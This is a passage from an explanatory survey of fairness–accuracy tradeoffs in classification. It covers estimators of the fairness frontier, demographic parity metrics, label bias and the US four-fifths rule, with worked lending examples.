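The shapes of the curves differed greatly between data sets. Near-perfect fairness seemed much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. On CelebA, the demographic parity gap stayed small until accuracy passed 90% and then rose sharply. Taufiq and colleagues conclude that a single tolerance for every data set makes little sense. The curves support this conclusion with respect to accuracy, but they don't show whether a regulator should accept a larger gap because accuracy is harder to keep.

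They then plotted the results of seven other approaches on the charts, most with about forty models per experiment. The table shows the share of results above the upper limit of the Bernstein intervals. The second column pools demographic parity with equalized odds and equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. The last four columns cover demographic parity alone.

| Method | All measures | All measures, stricter count | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | Jigsaw |
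|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 91% |
| Post-processing with randomized thresholds | 35% | 23% | 67% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| Penalty on average log σ(score) | 33% | 25% | 73% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Reductions method | 21% | 18% | 87% | 17% | – | – |
| Penalty on average scores | 14% | 11% | 40% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Density-based method | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
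| Separate models, same loss as the single network | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The density-based method estimates each group's selection rate by smoothing the group's scores, which provides a usable gradient for training. This method and the separate models rarely exceeded the limit.

The stricter count also allows for sampling error in the competing models. It replaces each suspicious result with a best case, which combines the highest plausible accuracy with the smallest plausible gap, and counts the result only if this best case is still above the upper limit. Confidence drops to 90%, because either the limit or the best case can be wrong. The share for adversarial training falls by more than half, so many of its results were too close to the limit to be sure they were above it.

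The pooled figures are a poor guide to demographic parity. For the reductions method, the pooled 21% is also hard to reconcile with the separate tables, which include the method only for Adult and COMPAS. Across the three fairness measures, 83% to 90% of its results were suboptimal on Adult and 17% to 30% on COMPAS, and the simple average of the six figures is 55%. The researchers also list training times for the method on CelebA and Jigsaw, but even if none of its results there were suboptimal, the average across all four data sets would be 27%.

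The 87% on Adult probably exaggerates the method's weakness, though. Taufiq and colleagues spread its limits on the parity gap evenly between 0 and 1, but ordinary training on Adult gives a gap of only about 0.2. At least four fifths of the limits were therefore too loose to change anything, and most of those models were probably nearly identical to one unconstrained classifier. If that classifier falls just above the confidence interval, the same result is counted many times.

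Shares from different data sets aren't comparable either. Adversarial training was always suboptimal on Adult and never on COMPAS, but COMPAS had only 617 calibration cases, which made the intervals so wide that a method has to do very badly to land above the limit. The post-processing results look less favorable than Cruz and Hardt's, but they come from one algorithm applied to one ordinary classifier per experiment, without a search for the most accurate starting model.

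In an average experiment, the single network took about 105 minutes, or about 300 with the two extra models, compared with roughly 4,000 for forty ordinary models. Post-processing also needs only one trained model, but forty adjustments of ten minutes each brought its total to about 500 minutes.

The true curve is unknown for real data, so Taufiq and colleagues also tested the intervals on synthetic data for which it is known. Each person has one feature, centered at 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and the label depends on whether the feature is above 0.5, with 10% of labels flipped. After training on 5,000 cases, the network's curve followed the true one closely, and with 2,000 calibration cases all four kinds of interval contained the true curve. This test is easy because the true curve consists of single-threshold classifiers, which are exactly what the conditioned logistic regression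 can produce.

### When most records lack the group

The limits so far require every calibration record to include the person's group. Taufiq and colleagues consider a lender that knows the group for only a few people and predicts it for the rest. When the predictions were less than 90% accurate, treating them as true gave intervals that missed parts of the measured curves.

The correction treats the true gap as the gap between predicted groups plus the difference between the true and predicted gaps. The lender calculates an interval for the predicted gap from the large set. It then repeatedly resamples the people in the small set, where it knows both the true and the predicted group, to get an interval for the difference. Adding the two intervals gives one for the true gap. If each has 95% confidence, the sum has at least 90%, though the resampling step is only approximate. In the tests,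 with 50 complete records and 2,000 to 2,500 incomplete ones, the corrected intervals were wider but contained the measured curves. Fifty people is a very small sample for resampling, particularly if few of them belong to the smaller group.

### A classifier with an adjustable tolerance

In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi published another method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, that covers the whole curve with one trained model. It keeps the separate group thresholds of Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, but trains the network so that those thresholds work better. To change the tolerance, the lender only has to search for new thresholds, which took about 0.05 seconds on CelebA.

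The idea comes from a formula for the accuracy of a threshold classifier at tolerance δ:

accuracy at δ = accuracy at parity + average of |2η − 1| over the people whose decision differs from the parity decision,

where everyone else counts as zero in the average. Take two members of group 0 with repayment probabilities of 55% and 51%. In the uniform example, parity sets their group's threshold at 0.556, so the lender refuses both. If it loosens the tolerance and the threshold drops to 0.54, it approves the 55% applicant and avoids 0.10 expected errors. Approving the 51% applicant would avoid only 0.02, and the threshold has to fall much further first. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that accuracy recovers fastest when people are bunched near the parity threshold.

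During training, the last layers of the network learn to predict the label from the features that the earlier layers produce. The earlier layers minimize a weighted sum of the prediction loss and a distance loss. For anyone whose score is between the ordinary threshold and their group's parity threshold, the distance loss is the distance to the parity threshold. For everyone else, it is zero. The parity thresholds depend on the scores, so they change during training. Smooth proxies for the selection counts make it possible to calculate how the thresholds change.

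The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that bunching helps at every tolerance. Moving someone's probability from 51% to 55% raises accuracy without a constraint, but it lowers accuracy at parity by the same amount because refusing that person becomes a bigger mistake. This makes the curve steeper. New features can't contain more information than the old ones, so a lender who already knew the true probabilities would gain nothing. Any real improvement must come from compensating for errors in the estimated probabilities, and the case for the method depends on its experiments.

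Sakata and Fukuchi used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, CelebA (with attractiveness as the label) and UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs and where the task is to predict whether a person is at least 30. They compared five methods at ten settings each and averaged five runs. Their main measure is the hypervolume (larger is better), which is the area that a curve dominates on a chart of accuracy and gap after both axes are rescaled.

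| Data set | New method | Group thresholds, ordinary training | You Only Train Once | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

EPO and FairBiNN balance accuracy and fairness during training and need a new model for each setting. FairBiNN did best on UTKFace and COMPAS. On a second measure, the area between a curve's worst points and the ideal corner, the new method did better than both on all four data sets, because some settings of EPO and FairBiNN gave very poor results.

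The most useful comparison is with ordinary training plus group thresholds, since it isolates what the new training adds. The gain is clear on CelebA, where hypervolume varied between runs by only 0.005 for the new method and 0.026 for ordinary training. On Adult, the average gain was 0.016, but each method had a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the published quartiles of the run-by-run differences are the middle three of the five values, they imply that the new method scored at least 0.027 lower than ordinary training in one run. On COMPAS, the median difference was 0.002, practically a tie. The new method took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train. A lender with tabular data may well decide that ordinary training is good enough, which would fit Cruz and Hardt's findings.

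You Only Train Once had the smallest hypervolume on every data set, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to it. Sakata and Fukuchi note that such a network typically has to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones, but they don't report making it that wide. They also picked the version of their own method with the largest hypervolume on validation data, the same measure they used for scoring, but picked the You Only Train Once network by its validation loss.

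Even so, the result is a reason for caution about Taufiq and colleagues' lower limit. If the single network can be this far from the best curve, Δ may be large, and two extra models with the same loss may not reveal it.

Sakata and Fukuchi report standard deviations and quartiles over five runs, but no confidence intervals. The upper limit works for any trained model, so a lender could add it to Sakata and Fukuchi's method. The lender would set the thresholds on one part of its held-out data and calculate the limits on another. With 1,000 calibration cases and ten tolerances, Hoeffding's margin for accuracy would be 5.5 points for all ten limits to hold at once.

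## Estimating the limit that no classifier can beat

The limits that Taufiq and colleagues calculate apply to one kind of model. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, by Sharma and colleagues (November 2026), estimates the exact frontier, which is the best curve that any classifier can achieve using the same features and each person's group. The method needs only each person's group and soft label, the probability that the person's label is positive. A lender could give an auditor these two columns and keep the applicants' files private.

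Without a parity constraint, the best classifier's decision about a person with soft label c is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The average of these probabilities is the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error. With a parity constraint, the method also has to estimate each group's share of the population and search for the right penalty weight λ.

### From soft labels to a curve

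1. Divide the people at random into two parts, and calculate the group shares π₀ and π₁ on the first.
2. Pick a λ and set the thresholds, 1/2 + λ/(2π₀) for the favored group and 1/2 − λ/(2π₁) for the other. Replace any threshold below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.
3. On the second part, approve everyone whose soft label reaches their group's threshold. The difference between the two selection rates estimates the gap. For the error rate, count 1 − c for each person approved and c for each person refused, and take the average.
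4. If the gap is still too large, raise λ. If it has reversed, lower λ. Halve the search interval each time.

The search starts with the interval from 0 to the larger group's share. At the upper end, the thresholds approve essentially nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, so the value that gives parity must lie within the interval.

Suppose the first part shows two groups of equal size, so the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. The second part has six people, with soft labels of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55 in group 0 and 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 in group 1.

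| λ | Thresholds | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Signed gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67 points | 27.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | −33 points | 39.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 32.5% |

The second λ overshoots, the third gives parity, and the search stops. An implementation should follow step 4 rather than the paper's printed algorithm, which changes the wrong end of the interval. After λ = 0.25, the printed algorithm would move to 0.375, where the gap is −67 points.

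### How many soft labels the method needs

Soft labels make estimates of the error rate much more precise. In the example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, an error rate measured on 1,000 people with yes-or-no labels has a standard error of 1.4 points. With exact soft labels, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points because the estimate no longer depends on who happens to repay. The standard error of the demographic parity gap is 3.1 points with either kind of label, since the gap is calculated without labels.

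The published formula loses most of this advantage. Sharma and colleagues write the error rate as the base rate plus a correction for the people approved. They calculate the base rate from the first part of the data and the correction from the second. With 1,000 people in each part, the standard error in the same example rises to 1.2 points. Calculating everything on the second part, as in step 3, avoids this increase.

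The theory assumes that the soft labels are exact and that within each group they are spread smoothly between 0 and 1, since the gap jumps when a threshold crosses many people with the same probability. The more tightly the probabilities cluster, the more data the guarantees require.

Estimating the thresholds also takes more data when the penalty weight λ is larger or the group is smaller. If λ is 0.05 and the group makes up 30% of the population, the theorem requires about 6,800 people in the first part to be 95% sure that a threshold is within 0.01 of its true value. Doubling λ multiplies this number by 4, and halving the group's share multiplies it by 16. The threshold formula divides λ by the estimated share, which magnifies any error in a small share. With no constraint, λ is zero and the lender doesn't need the shares.

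These sample sizes are very conservative. A normal approximation gives about 620 people instead of 6,800, and about 6,000 for a group with a 15% share. For the error rate, the theorem requires about 860,000 people in the second part to estimate it within one point with 95% confidence, but fewer than 800 would be enough in the evenly spread example.

More importantly, the guarantees hold only for one λ, fixed before anyone looks at the data. The search in step 4 picks each new λ according to the measured gap and stops when that gap is small enough, so a measured gap of zero is partly a product of the search. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest fixing a grid of λ values in advance and dividing the error probability among them. They also think a guarantee may be possible for every λ at once, because the classifiers differ in only one number, but they don't prove one. A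 lender could also keep a third part of the data to measure the final point.

### The experiments and a curve below the limit

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The first is synthetic, with 100 features drawn from normal distributions, so they could calculate the true probabilities. The second is CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that about 50 people each labeled, with the share of people who gave each answer serving as the soft label. The photographs have no demographic groups, so the researchers divided the ten kinds of object in two ways, such as animals against artifacts, and used one division as the label and the other as the group. The third is Adult, where the soft labels are the predictions of a logistic regression.

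They compared the estimated curve with the reductions method (under the name Exp-Grad), with OxonFair, which tunes a trained model's thresholds on validation data, and with Fairret, which adds a smooth fairness penalty to training. Averaged over five runs, the estimate was below all three and varied the least. The low variation isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because the method trains no classifier and has no noise from yes-or-no labels. Five runs can therefore produce nearly the same curve even if it is wrong.

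A fourth method, MIFPO, gave an even lower curve in almost every comparison for demographic parity. It comes from Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor's *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024), which studies fair representations, altered versions of the data that reveal little about a person's group. The parity gap of any classifier trained on the altered data can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' altered data. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of values.

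Kozdoba and colleagues prove that the search for the best representation can be limited to representations in which each altered value comes from at most one original value per group. People with the same probability of a positive label can also share a value without loss. So MIFPO fits a calibrated model in each group, sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, and searches for the best way to map the bins of both groups to common values.

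With exact parity and two groups of equal size, this amounts to pairing people across groups. The six people in the table can be paired as 0.90 with 0.80, 0.70 with 0.40, and 0.55 with 0.20. A lender who can't tell the members of a pair apart has to treat them alike. The pairs' average probabilities are 0.85, 0.55 and 0.375, so the lender approves the first two pairs and refuses the third. The error rate is (0.15 + 0.45 + 0.375)/3 = 32.5%, the same as with group thresholds, and no other pairing gives a lower rate.

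MIFPO's curve falls below one that is supposed to be the limit. Sharma and colleagues reply that MIFPO optimizes a proxy that depends on the particular data set and isn't guaranteed to find the true frontier, so a large distance from its curve doesn't show how much a method could improve. This doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, because the two frontiers are identical if all the probabilities are known. A classifier's decision is itself a representation with two values, whose total variation distance equals the gap, and the best classifier trained on any representation has a gap no larger than that representation's total variation distance. MIFPO's solver may miss the lowest point, but that would make its curve too high.

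Several other differences could explain the result. MIFPO uses the same soft labels to choose its representation and to measure the error, so it can fit chance patterns in them. It also rounds probabilities into bins, and it can randomize, which helps when many people share a soft label.

The estimated curve may also be too high in places, because the search tests only a few values of λ, mostly near parity, and interpolates between them. In the six-person example, a straight line from the unconstrained point to parity gives an error rate of 30.0% at a gap of 33 points. A λ of 0.0625, which the search did not test, gives 29.2% at the same gap. So a classifier slightly below the estimated curve is not necessarily below the true limit.

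### A limit of what?

Nobody knows the true probabilities for the Adult dataset, and a logistic regression can't represent every pattern in the features. The curve's meaning depends on how the regression's predictions are wrong.

| Soft labels | What the estimated curve shows |
|---|---|
| True probabilities | The best that any classifier can do with these features |
| Calibrated within each group, but coarse | The best that thresholds on these predictions can do |
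| Overconfident | Possibly a curve that no classifier can reach |
| Underconfident | Possibly a curve that existing classifiers already beat |

When predictions are calibrated, 60% of the people given a probability of 60% have a positive label. Suppose half of these people really have a probability of 90% and the other half 30%. Approving them all gives an error rate of 40%, which is also the limit estimated from the soft labels. A model that can tell the two halves apart has an error rate of 20%. The lender can therefore already reach the estimated "limit" by setting thresholds, and a better model could go well below it.

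*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an extreme case in which perfectly calibrated soft labels overestimate the lowest error rate possible without a fairness constraint. If the features fully determine the label and half the labels are positive, that rate is zero. A model that assigns everyone a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate from its soft labels is 50%.

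At a fixed λ, and with known group shares, errors in the soft labels can change the lowest value of error rate + λ × signed gap by at most the labels' average error. If the labels are off by 3 percentage points on average, the curve could be off by up to 3 percentage points, about twice the accuracy lost to parity in Chai and colleagues' experiment on Adult. The curve's shape may be more reliable than its height, since all points on the curve share some of the error.

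The result on Adult therefore shows only that the other methods did no better than the curve implied by a logistic regression. Boosted trees might still beat that curve.

The problem with CIFAR-10H is instead that its soft labels reflect a harder task than the original labels. The people who supplied the soft labels saw images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while the collectors of the original labels had worked from larger versions. When Ushio and colleagues used the soft labels to estimate the lowest possible error rate for telling animals from other objects, their estimate was above the 0.05% error rate that a trained network had already achieved.

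Averaging a limited number of answers has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. If people in general are evenly split on an image, it should count as an error rate of 50%, but with 50 answers the minority share averages only about 44%. Ushio and colleagues show that this bias is at most 0.28 percentage points for these photographs, whereas an earlier bound allowed up to 56. The new bound is small for most purposes, but it is more than five times the network's error rate.

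Sharma and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for soft labels that are distorted but still rank people correctly. The researcher collects one yes-or-no label per person and fits the rising step function that best matches those labels. The estimate approaches the true limit as the sample grows. They leave extending the method to fairness constraints for future work. A natural version would fit a separate function in each group, as MIFPO's calibration step already does, but this can't correct a logistic regression that ranks people wrongly.

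### Is the data or the method to blame?

An estimate of the limit helps a lender decide whether to improve its data or its method. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides unfairness into a part that comes from the data and a part that comes from the method. The limit represents the first part, and the distance between a classifier's accuracy and the limit at the same tolerance represents the second. If a lender's classifier has an error rate of 18% at a gap of 2 points, and the lowest possible error rate at that gap is 17%, a better method could remove at most one point of error, and any further improvement would require better data.

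They estimate the limit without assuming a particular type of model. For two groups and two labels, they search over the same four rates as Chai and colleagues but exclude combinations that no real classifier could have. For example, if the features are unrelated to both repayment and group, a classifier that uses only those features must approve repayers and defaulters in both groups at the same rate.

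The necessary restrictions come from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. They ensure that a decision contains no more information about a person's group and label than the features do. There are infinitely many of them, so the algorithm starts with none, finds the most accurate combination, adds the restriction that this combination violates most, and repeats. Adding a restriction never raises the accuracy, so stopping early still gives an upper bound. After one round, the bound was close to 100% accuracy at every tolerance, so the search is uninformative without the restrictions. The calculation relies on a model's estimated probabilities, so it can go wrong in the same way as soft labels.

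Wang and colleagues made this comparison for equalized odds, although their method also handles demographic parity. On Adult and COMPAS, the reductions method and a post-processing method called FairProjection came close to the limit. They conclude that new fairness methods for such data sets offer diminishing returns, and they cite a survey that had already counted nearly 400 methods. Cruz and Hardt's results are consistent with this. But to remove sampling error, Wang and colleagues trained on the entire data set and tested on cases from it. Their result therefore describes how these methods perform when the data set is the whole population, and a lender with a thousand records may be much further from its limit.

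They then erased some of the data. Each feature had a 10% chance of being erased in one group and a 10%, 50% or 70% chance in the other (women in Adult, African American defendants in COMPAS). They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As they erased more data, both the limit and the reductions method's curve fell. A new training method can't recover the erased information, so a lender with gaps like these in its records should spend its money on more complete data.

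Separating errors due to the data from errors due to the method is useful, but the limit alone is a poor measure of discrimination. If repayment were a coin flip for everybody, the limit would be 50% accuracy at every tolerance, even with no difference between the groups. The fall in the limit as the tolerance tightens is a better measure of what the data make unavoidable. The boundary between data and method also depends on the features. If the lender never asks about rent payments, the resulting errors are attributed to the data, even though the lender chose the questions.

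### How close limited data can get

Even a lender who uses the right method has to work from a finite sample. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney calculate how much this worsens the results. In their setup, two groups share a single linear model, each group's loss is its average squared prediction error, and unfairness is the difference between the two losses. A model with equal losses can still have a large demographic parity gap, which depends on selection rates, so their formulas don't apply directly to the curves discussed so far.

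Each point on their frontier minimizes a weighted average of the two groups' losses. A model fitted to a sample has a higher weighted average than the best model, but one group's loss may rise while the other's falls. The lender then ends up with a different compromise from the one it chose.

Similarly, in the evenly spread example, a lender who aims for demographic parity and misses by 3 points in either direction changes the error rate by less than 0.2 points. Someone who monitored only the error rate would probably not notice the miss.

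Fallah and colleagues also work out how much to sample from each group. If the lender already knows how the features are distributed in each group, it should collect more outcomes from the group with more weight in its objective and more variable features. If it has to learn those distributions from the same sample, and the features predict the outcome very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of outcomes from both.

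That rule depends on squared loss, but the choice of whom to sample also affects how precisely the lender can measure the parity gap. Testing classifier Q on 500 people from each group, instead of 700 and 300, would lower the standard error of its gap from 3.2 points to 2.9. The lender would then need another source for the true group shares to set the thresholds and weight the error rate, because it could not estimate those shares from a deliberately balanced sample.

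Their last result covers the whole frontier at once. With high probability, the fitted models' losses are close to the best ones at every weight, and the distance shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. So collecting more data from only the larger group eventually stops helping, as it does for the parity gap. Nobody has yet proved a similar guarantee for the soft-label frontier.

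## What the two axes leave out, and how a point on the curve is chosen

Even a lender that knew its frontier exactly would have trouble choosing a point on it, because the gap describes the decisions at one setting of the thresholds, and the error rate counts disagreements with recorded labels, which may be wrong.

### A zero gap with different scores

In the example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, thresholds of 0.556 for group 0 and 0.444 for group 1 give exact parity. The lender would make the same decisions if it subtracted 0.056 from every score in group 0, added 0.056 to every score in group 1, and approved everyone above 0.5. If it then had less money to lend and raised this common threshold to 0.8, it would approve 14.4% of group 0 and 6.9% of group 1. At a threshold of 0.2, it would approve 74.4% and 81.9%, so the gap would favor group 1.

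*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should stop relying on the demographic parity gap because it depends on the threshold. In one example, two people in one group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two in the other have scores of 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 selects one person from each group, so the gap is zero. A threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and one of two from the second, a gap of 50 points (the paper prints 0.67 by mistake).

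Comparing average scores avoids the choice of threshold, but groups with equal averages can have very different selection rates. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint has the same weakness. Researchers still compare average scores, for example in *FairSHAP* (2025).

Han and colleagues propose two replacements. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of each group with scores of at most t, and f₀ and f₁ the corresponding densities. Then

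ABCC = ∫ |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| dt and ABPC = ∫ |f₀(t) − f₁(t)| dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. ABCC is the average absolute gap over all possible common thresholds. Half of ABPC is the total variation distance, the largest gap that any decision based on the score alone could have. For the original scores in the evenly spread example, ABCC is 0.10 and ABPC is 0.40. The largest possible gap is therefore 20 points, which a common threshold of 0.8 produces.

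ABPC and ABCC are both zero only when the two groups have the same distribution of scores. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) uses this condition as its constraint, requiring equal selection rates at every threshold. Unlike ABCC, ABPC doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, but ABCC is easier to estimate because it doesn't require a smoothed density.

Han and colleagues tested three kinds of training on ten splits of several data sets. The table shows their average results for predicting employment from US census data, with men and women as the groups. The penalty applied to the difference in average scores between the groups, and the adversary was trained to predict a person's sex from the score.

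| Training | Accuracy | Gap | Difference in average scores | ABCC | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 5.5 points | 6.7 points | 0.071 | 0.42 |
| Penalty | 81.6% | 1.0 point | 0.4 points | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| Adversary | 77.7% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The penalty and the adversary achieved about the same gap, but the penalized network had three times the ABCC of the adversarially trained one. Some decision based on the penalized network's scores would have a gap of about 11 points. On Adult, with groups defined by sex, the penalty cut the difference in average scores from 25.9 points to 1.3 but the gap only from 21.8 to 15.6. Lohaus and colleagues had found the same failure with the covariance constraint.

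Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy, since the adversary reached a low ABCC only with a large loss of accuracy. But the loss may come from adversarial training and not from the stricter requirement, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In the evenly spread example, the lender could replace each score with the person's rank within their own group. The ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so ABCC is zero, and approving the top 44.4% of each group gives exactly the thresholds of 0.556 and 0.444. When the lender knows the groups and the true probabilities, requiring parity at every threshold adds no more error to this decision than requiring it at one. But the ranks aren't probabilities of repayment, so the lender couldn't use them to set interest rates.

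The simple gap is still the right measure for a lender that makes one yes-or-no decision with fixed thresholds. Demographic parity is a condition on decisions, and with two groups a gap of zero satisfies it. If this lender uses a separate threshold for each group on the original scores, ABCC stays at 0.10 even though the approval rates are equal. ABCC and ABPC are more useful when the score itself has consequences, such as when it sets the interest rate or when branches apply their own thresholds. A lender that expects to use only three or four thresholds can report the gap at each, which is easier to interpret than an average over many thresholds it won't use.

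### When the labels understate one group's merit

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay. The lender's labels come from loan officers, who wrongly recorded 10 of the 50 good applicants in group 1 as bad risks. Here are three possible classifiers.

| People approved | Gap | Error against the records | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone recorded as a good risk | 10 points | 0% | 5% |
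| The same people and the 10 mislabeled ones | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| The same people and 10 who would default | 0 | 5% | 10% |

Parity lowers accuracy by 5 points when measured against the records, but it can actually remove all the errors or double them, depending on whom the lender adds. The last two classifiers have the same recorded error and the same gap, so a chart of those two quantities can't be used to choose between them.

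Parity is more likely to reduce the true errors if the bias doesn't change the order in which group 1's applicants are ranked. Suppose the true repayment probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both groups, but the records list one in five of group 1's repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters. Each recorded probability in group 1 is then 0.8 times the true one, as in the evenly spread example used so far. Exact parity raises the error rate against the records by 0.35 points but lowers the true error rate from 25.8% to 25.3%. The best rule would approve everyone with a true probability above 0.5, which is half of each group, and have an error rate of 25%. Parity approves only 44.4% of each group because the biased labels also lower the shared approval rate.

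Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this idea in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) by adding more and more bias to a data set and scoring models on both fair and biased data. *How to be fair?* (2024) reviews the experiment and agrees that the results support the 2019 paper's claim that the trade-off is a false notion. But Wick and colleagues also report that under a second kind of bias, in who is included in the data, every fairness method failed except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from unlabeled records.

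Experiments that add bias to labels can show the effects of label bias, but not whether a particular lender's labels are biased. *ABCFair* (2024) used a data set on school performance in which each record has both a biased and an unbiased label. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested against those labels, but when they were tested against the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. Methods with better trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. These results are averages over five splits of one data set, but they show that choosing the method with the best trade-off on the recorded labels can be a mistake.

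Defenders of recorded accuracy reasonably reply that bias in the labels has to be shown, not assumed. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) defines label bias as any dependence of the recorded label on the group, such as school grades that are higher in one group for the same potential. That definition counts every difference in base rates as bias, because the paper aims for decisions based on a true quality that it assumes doesn't depend on the group. The assumption may be fair for potential, but it is much less safe for loan repayment, where a gap between groups may reflect real differences in income or job security. Those differences may have unjust causes, but a lender that ignores them will make loans that people can't repay.

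The evenly spread example fits both accounts equally well, so the lender needs evidence beyond the recorded data. It could have staff reassess a sample of files without seeing the applicant's group, or compare the officers' labels with what borrowers later did. The second check covers only people who received a loan. To include the others, the lender could approve a few rejected applicants at random and weight each outcome by the inverse of its chance of being observed. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that learning from such weighted data can become very noisy when that chance is small.

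### The pull toward the larger group

A gap of zero also doesn't specify the positive prediction rate that the groups share. Lei, Gohari and Farnia show in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (2024) that training with a parity penalty on unbalanced data can bias a classifier toward the outcomes of the majority group.

The exact rule has the same tendency. Without a constraint, the lender in the evenly spread example approves 50% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1. If group 0 makes up 90% of the population, the most accurate rule with exact parity approves 49.0% of each group. If group 1 makes up 90%, it approves 39.0% of each. The smaller group's approval rate changes more in both cases because each changed decision has a larger effect on it.

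How harmful this is depends on the labels. If they are accurate, the pull is just the way to reach parity that loses the least accuracy. If they understate the merit of the majority group, the constraint makes the lender refuse good applicants in the other group to match a rate that was already too low. Lei and colleagues propose a remedy, SA-DRO, which makes training less sensitive to the proportions of the groups in the data. A researcher who draws a frontier should at least report both selection rates at each point, since this effect can't be seen from the gap alone.

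### The four-fifths rule

US employment guidelines use a ratio of selection rates, not a difference. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally see adverse impact when a group's selection rate is "less than four-fifths (4/5) (or eighty percent)" of the highest group's rate. The rule is a rough screen. A smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

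With selection rates of 50% and 37.5%, the ratio is 0.75, so the classifier fails. The table shows two ways to reach 0.8 in the evenly spread example.

| Thresholds | Selection rates | Ratio | Gap | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 50.0% and 37.5% | 0.75 | 12.5 points | 0 |
| 0.512 and 0.488 | 48.8% and 39.0% | 0.80 | 9.8 points | 0.017 points |
| 0.444 for everyone | 55.6% and 44.4% | 0.80 | 11.1 points | 0.35 points |

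Separate thresholds add fewer than two errors per 10,000 people. Lowering the common threshold adds about twenty times as many, but it holds everyone to the same standard. It also leaves a larger gap in selection rates when the test is passed, because the gap equals the higher selection rate times one minus the ratio, and lowering the threshold raises that rate.

For the same reason, the two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier that selects 10% of one group and 7% of the other has a gap of 3 points and a ratio of 0.70. One that selects 80% and 68% has a gap of 12 points and a ratio of 0.85. The first has the smaller gap, but only the second passes the four-fifths rule. The ranking by ratio reverses when refusals are compared instead. The first classifier refuses 90% and 93%, which are nearly equal, while the second refuses 20% and 32%, so members of the less favored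 group are 1.6 times as likely to be turned away. The gap is the same for approvals and refusals, which is a good reason to prefer it when neither outcome is rare. When a benefit is scarce, the ratio better reflects how much worse one group's chances are.

### The law in late 2026

The four-fifths rule helps identify disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls harder on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of such a case in employment. The worker shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. In terms of the frontier, that alternative is a classifier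 that dominates the employer's, so the employer doesn't have to give up accuracy for a smaller gap.

In that opinion, issued on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to decide by race. Such an opinion doesn't carry the weight of a court ruling, according to CBS News, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive it. The guidelines were still in effect in June. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts of them in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan.

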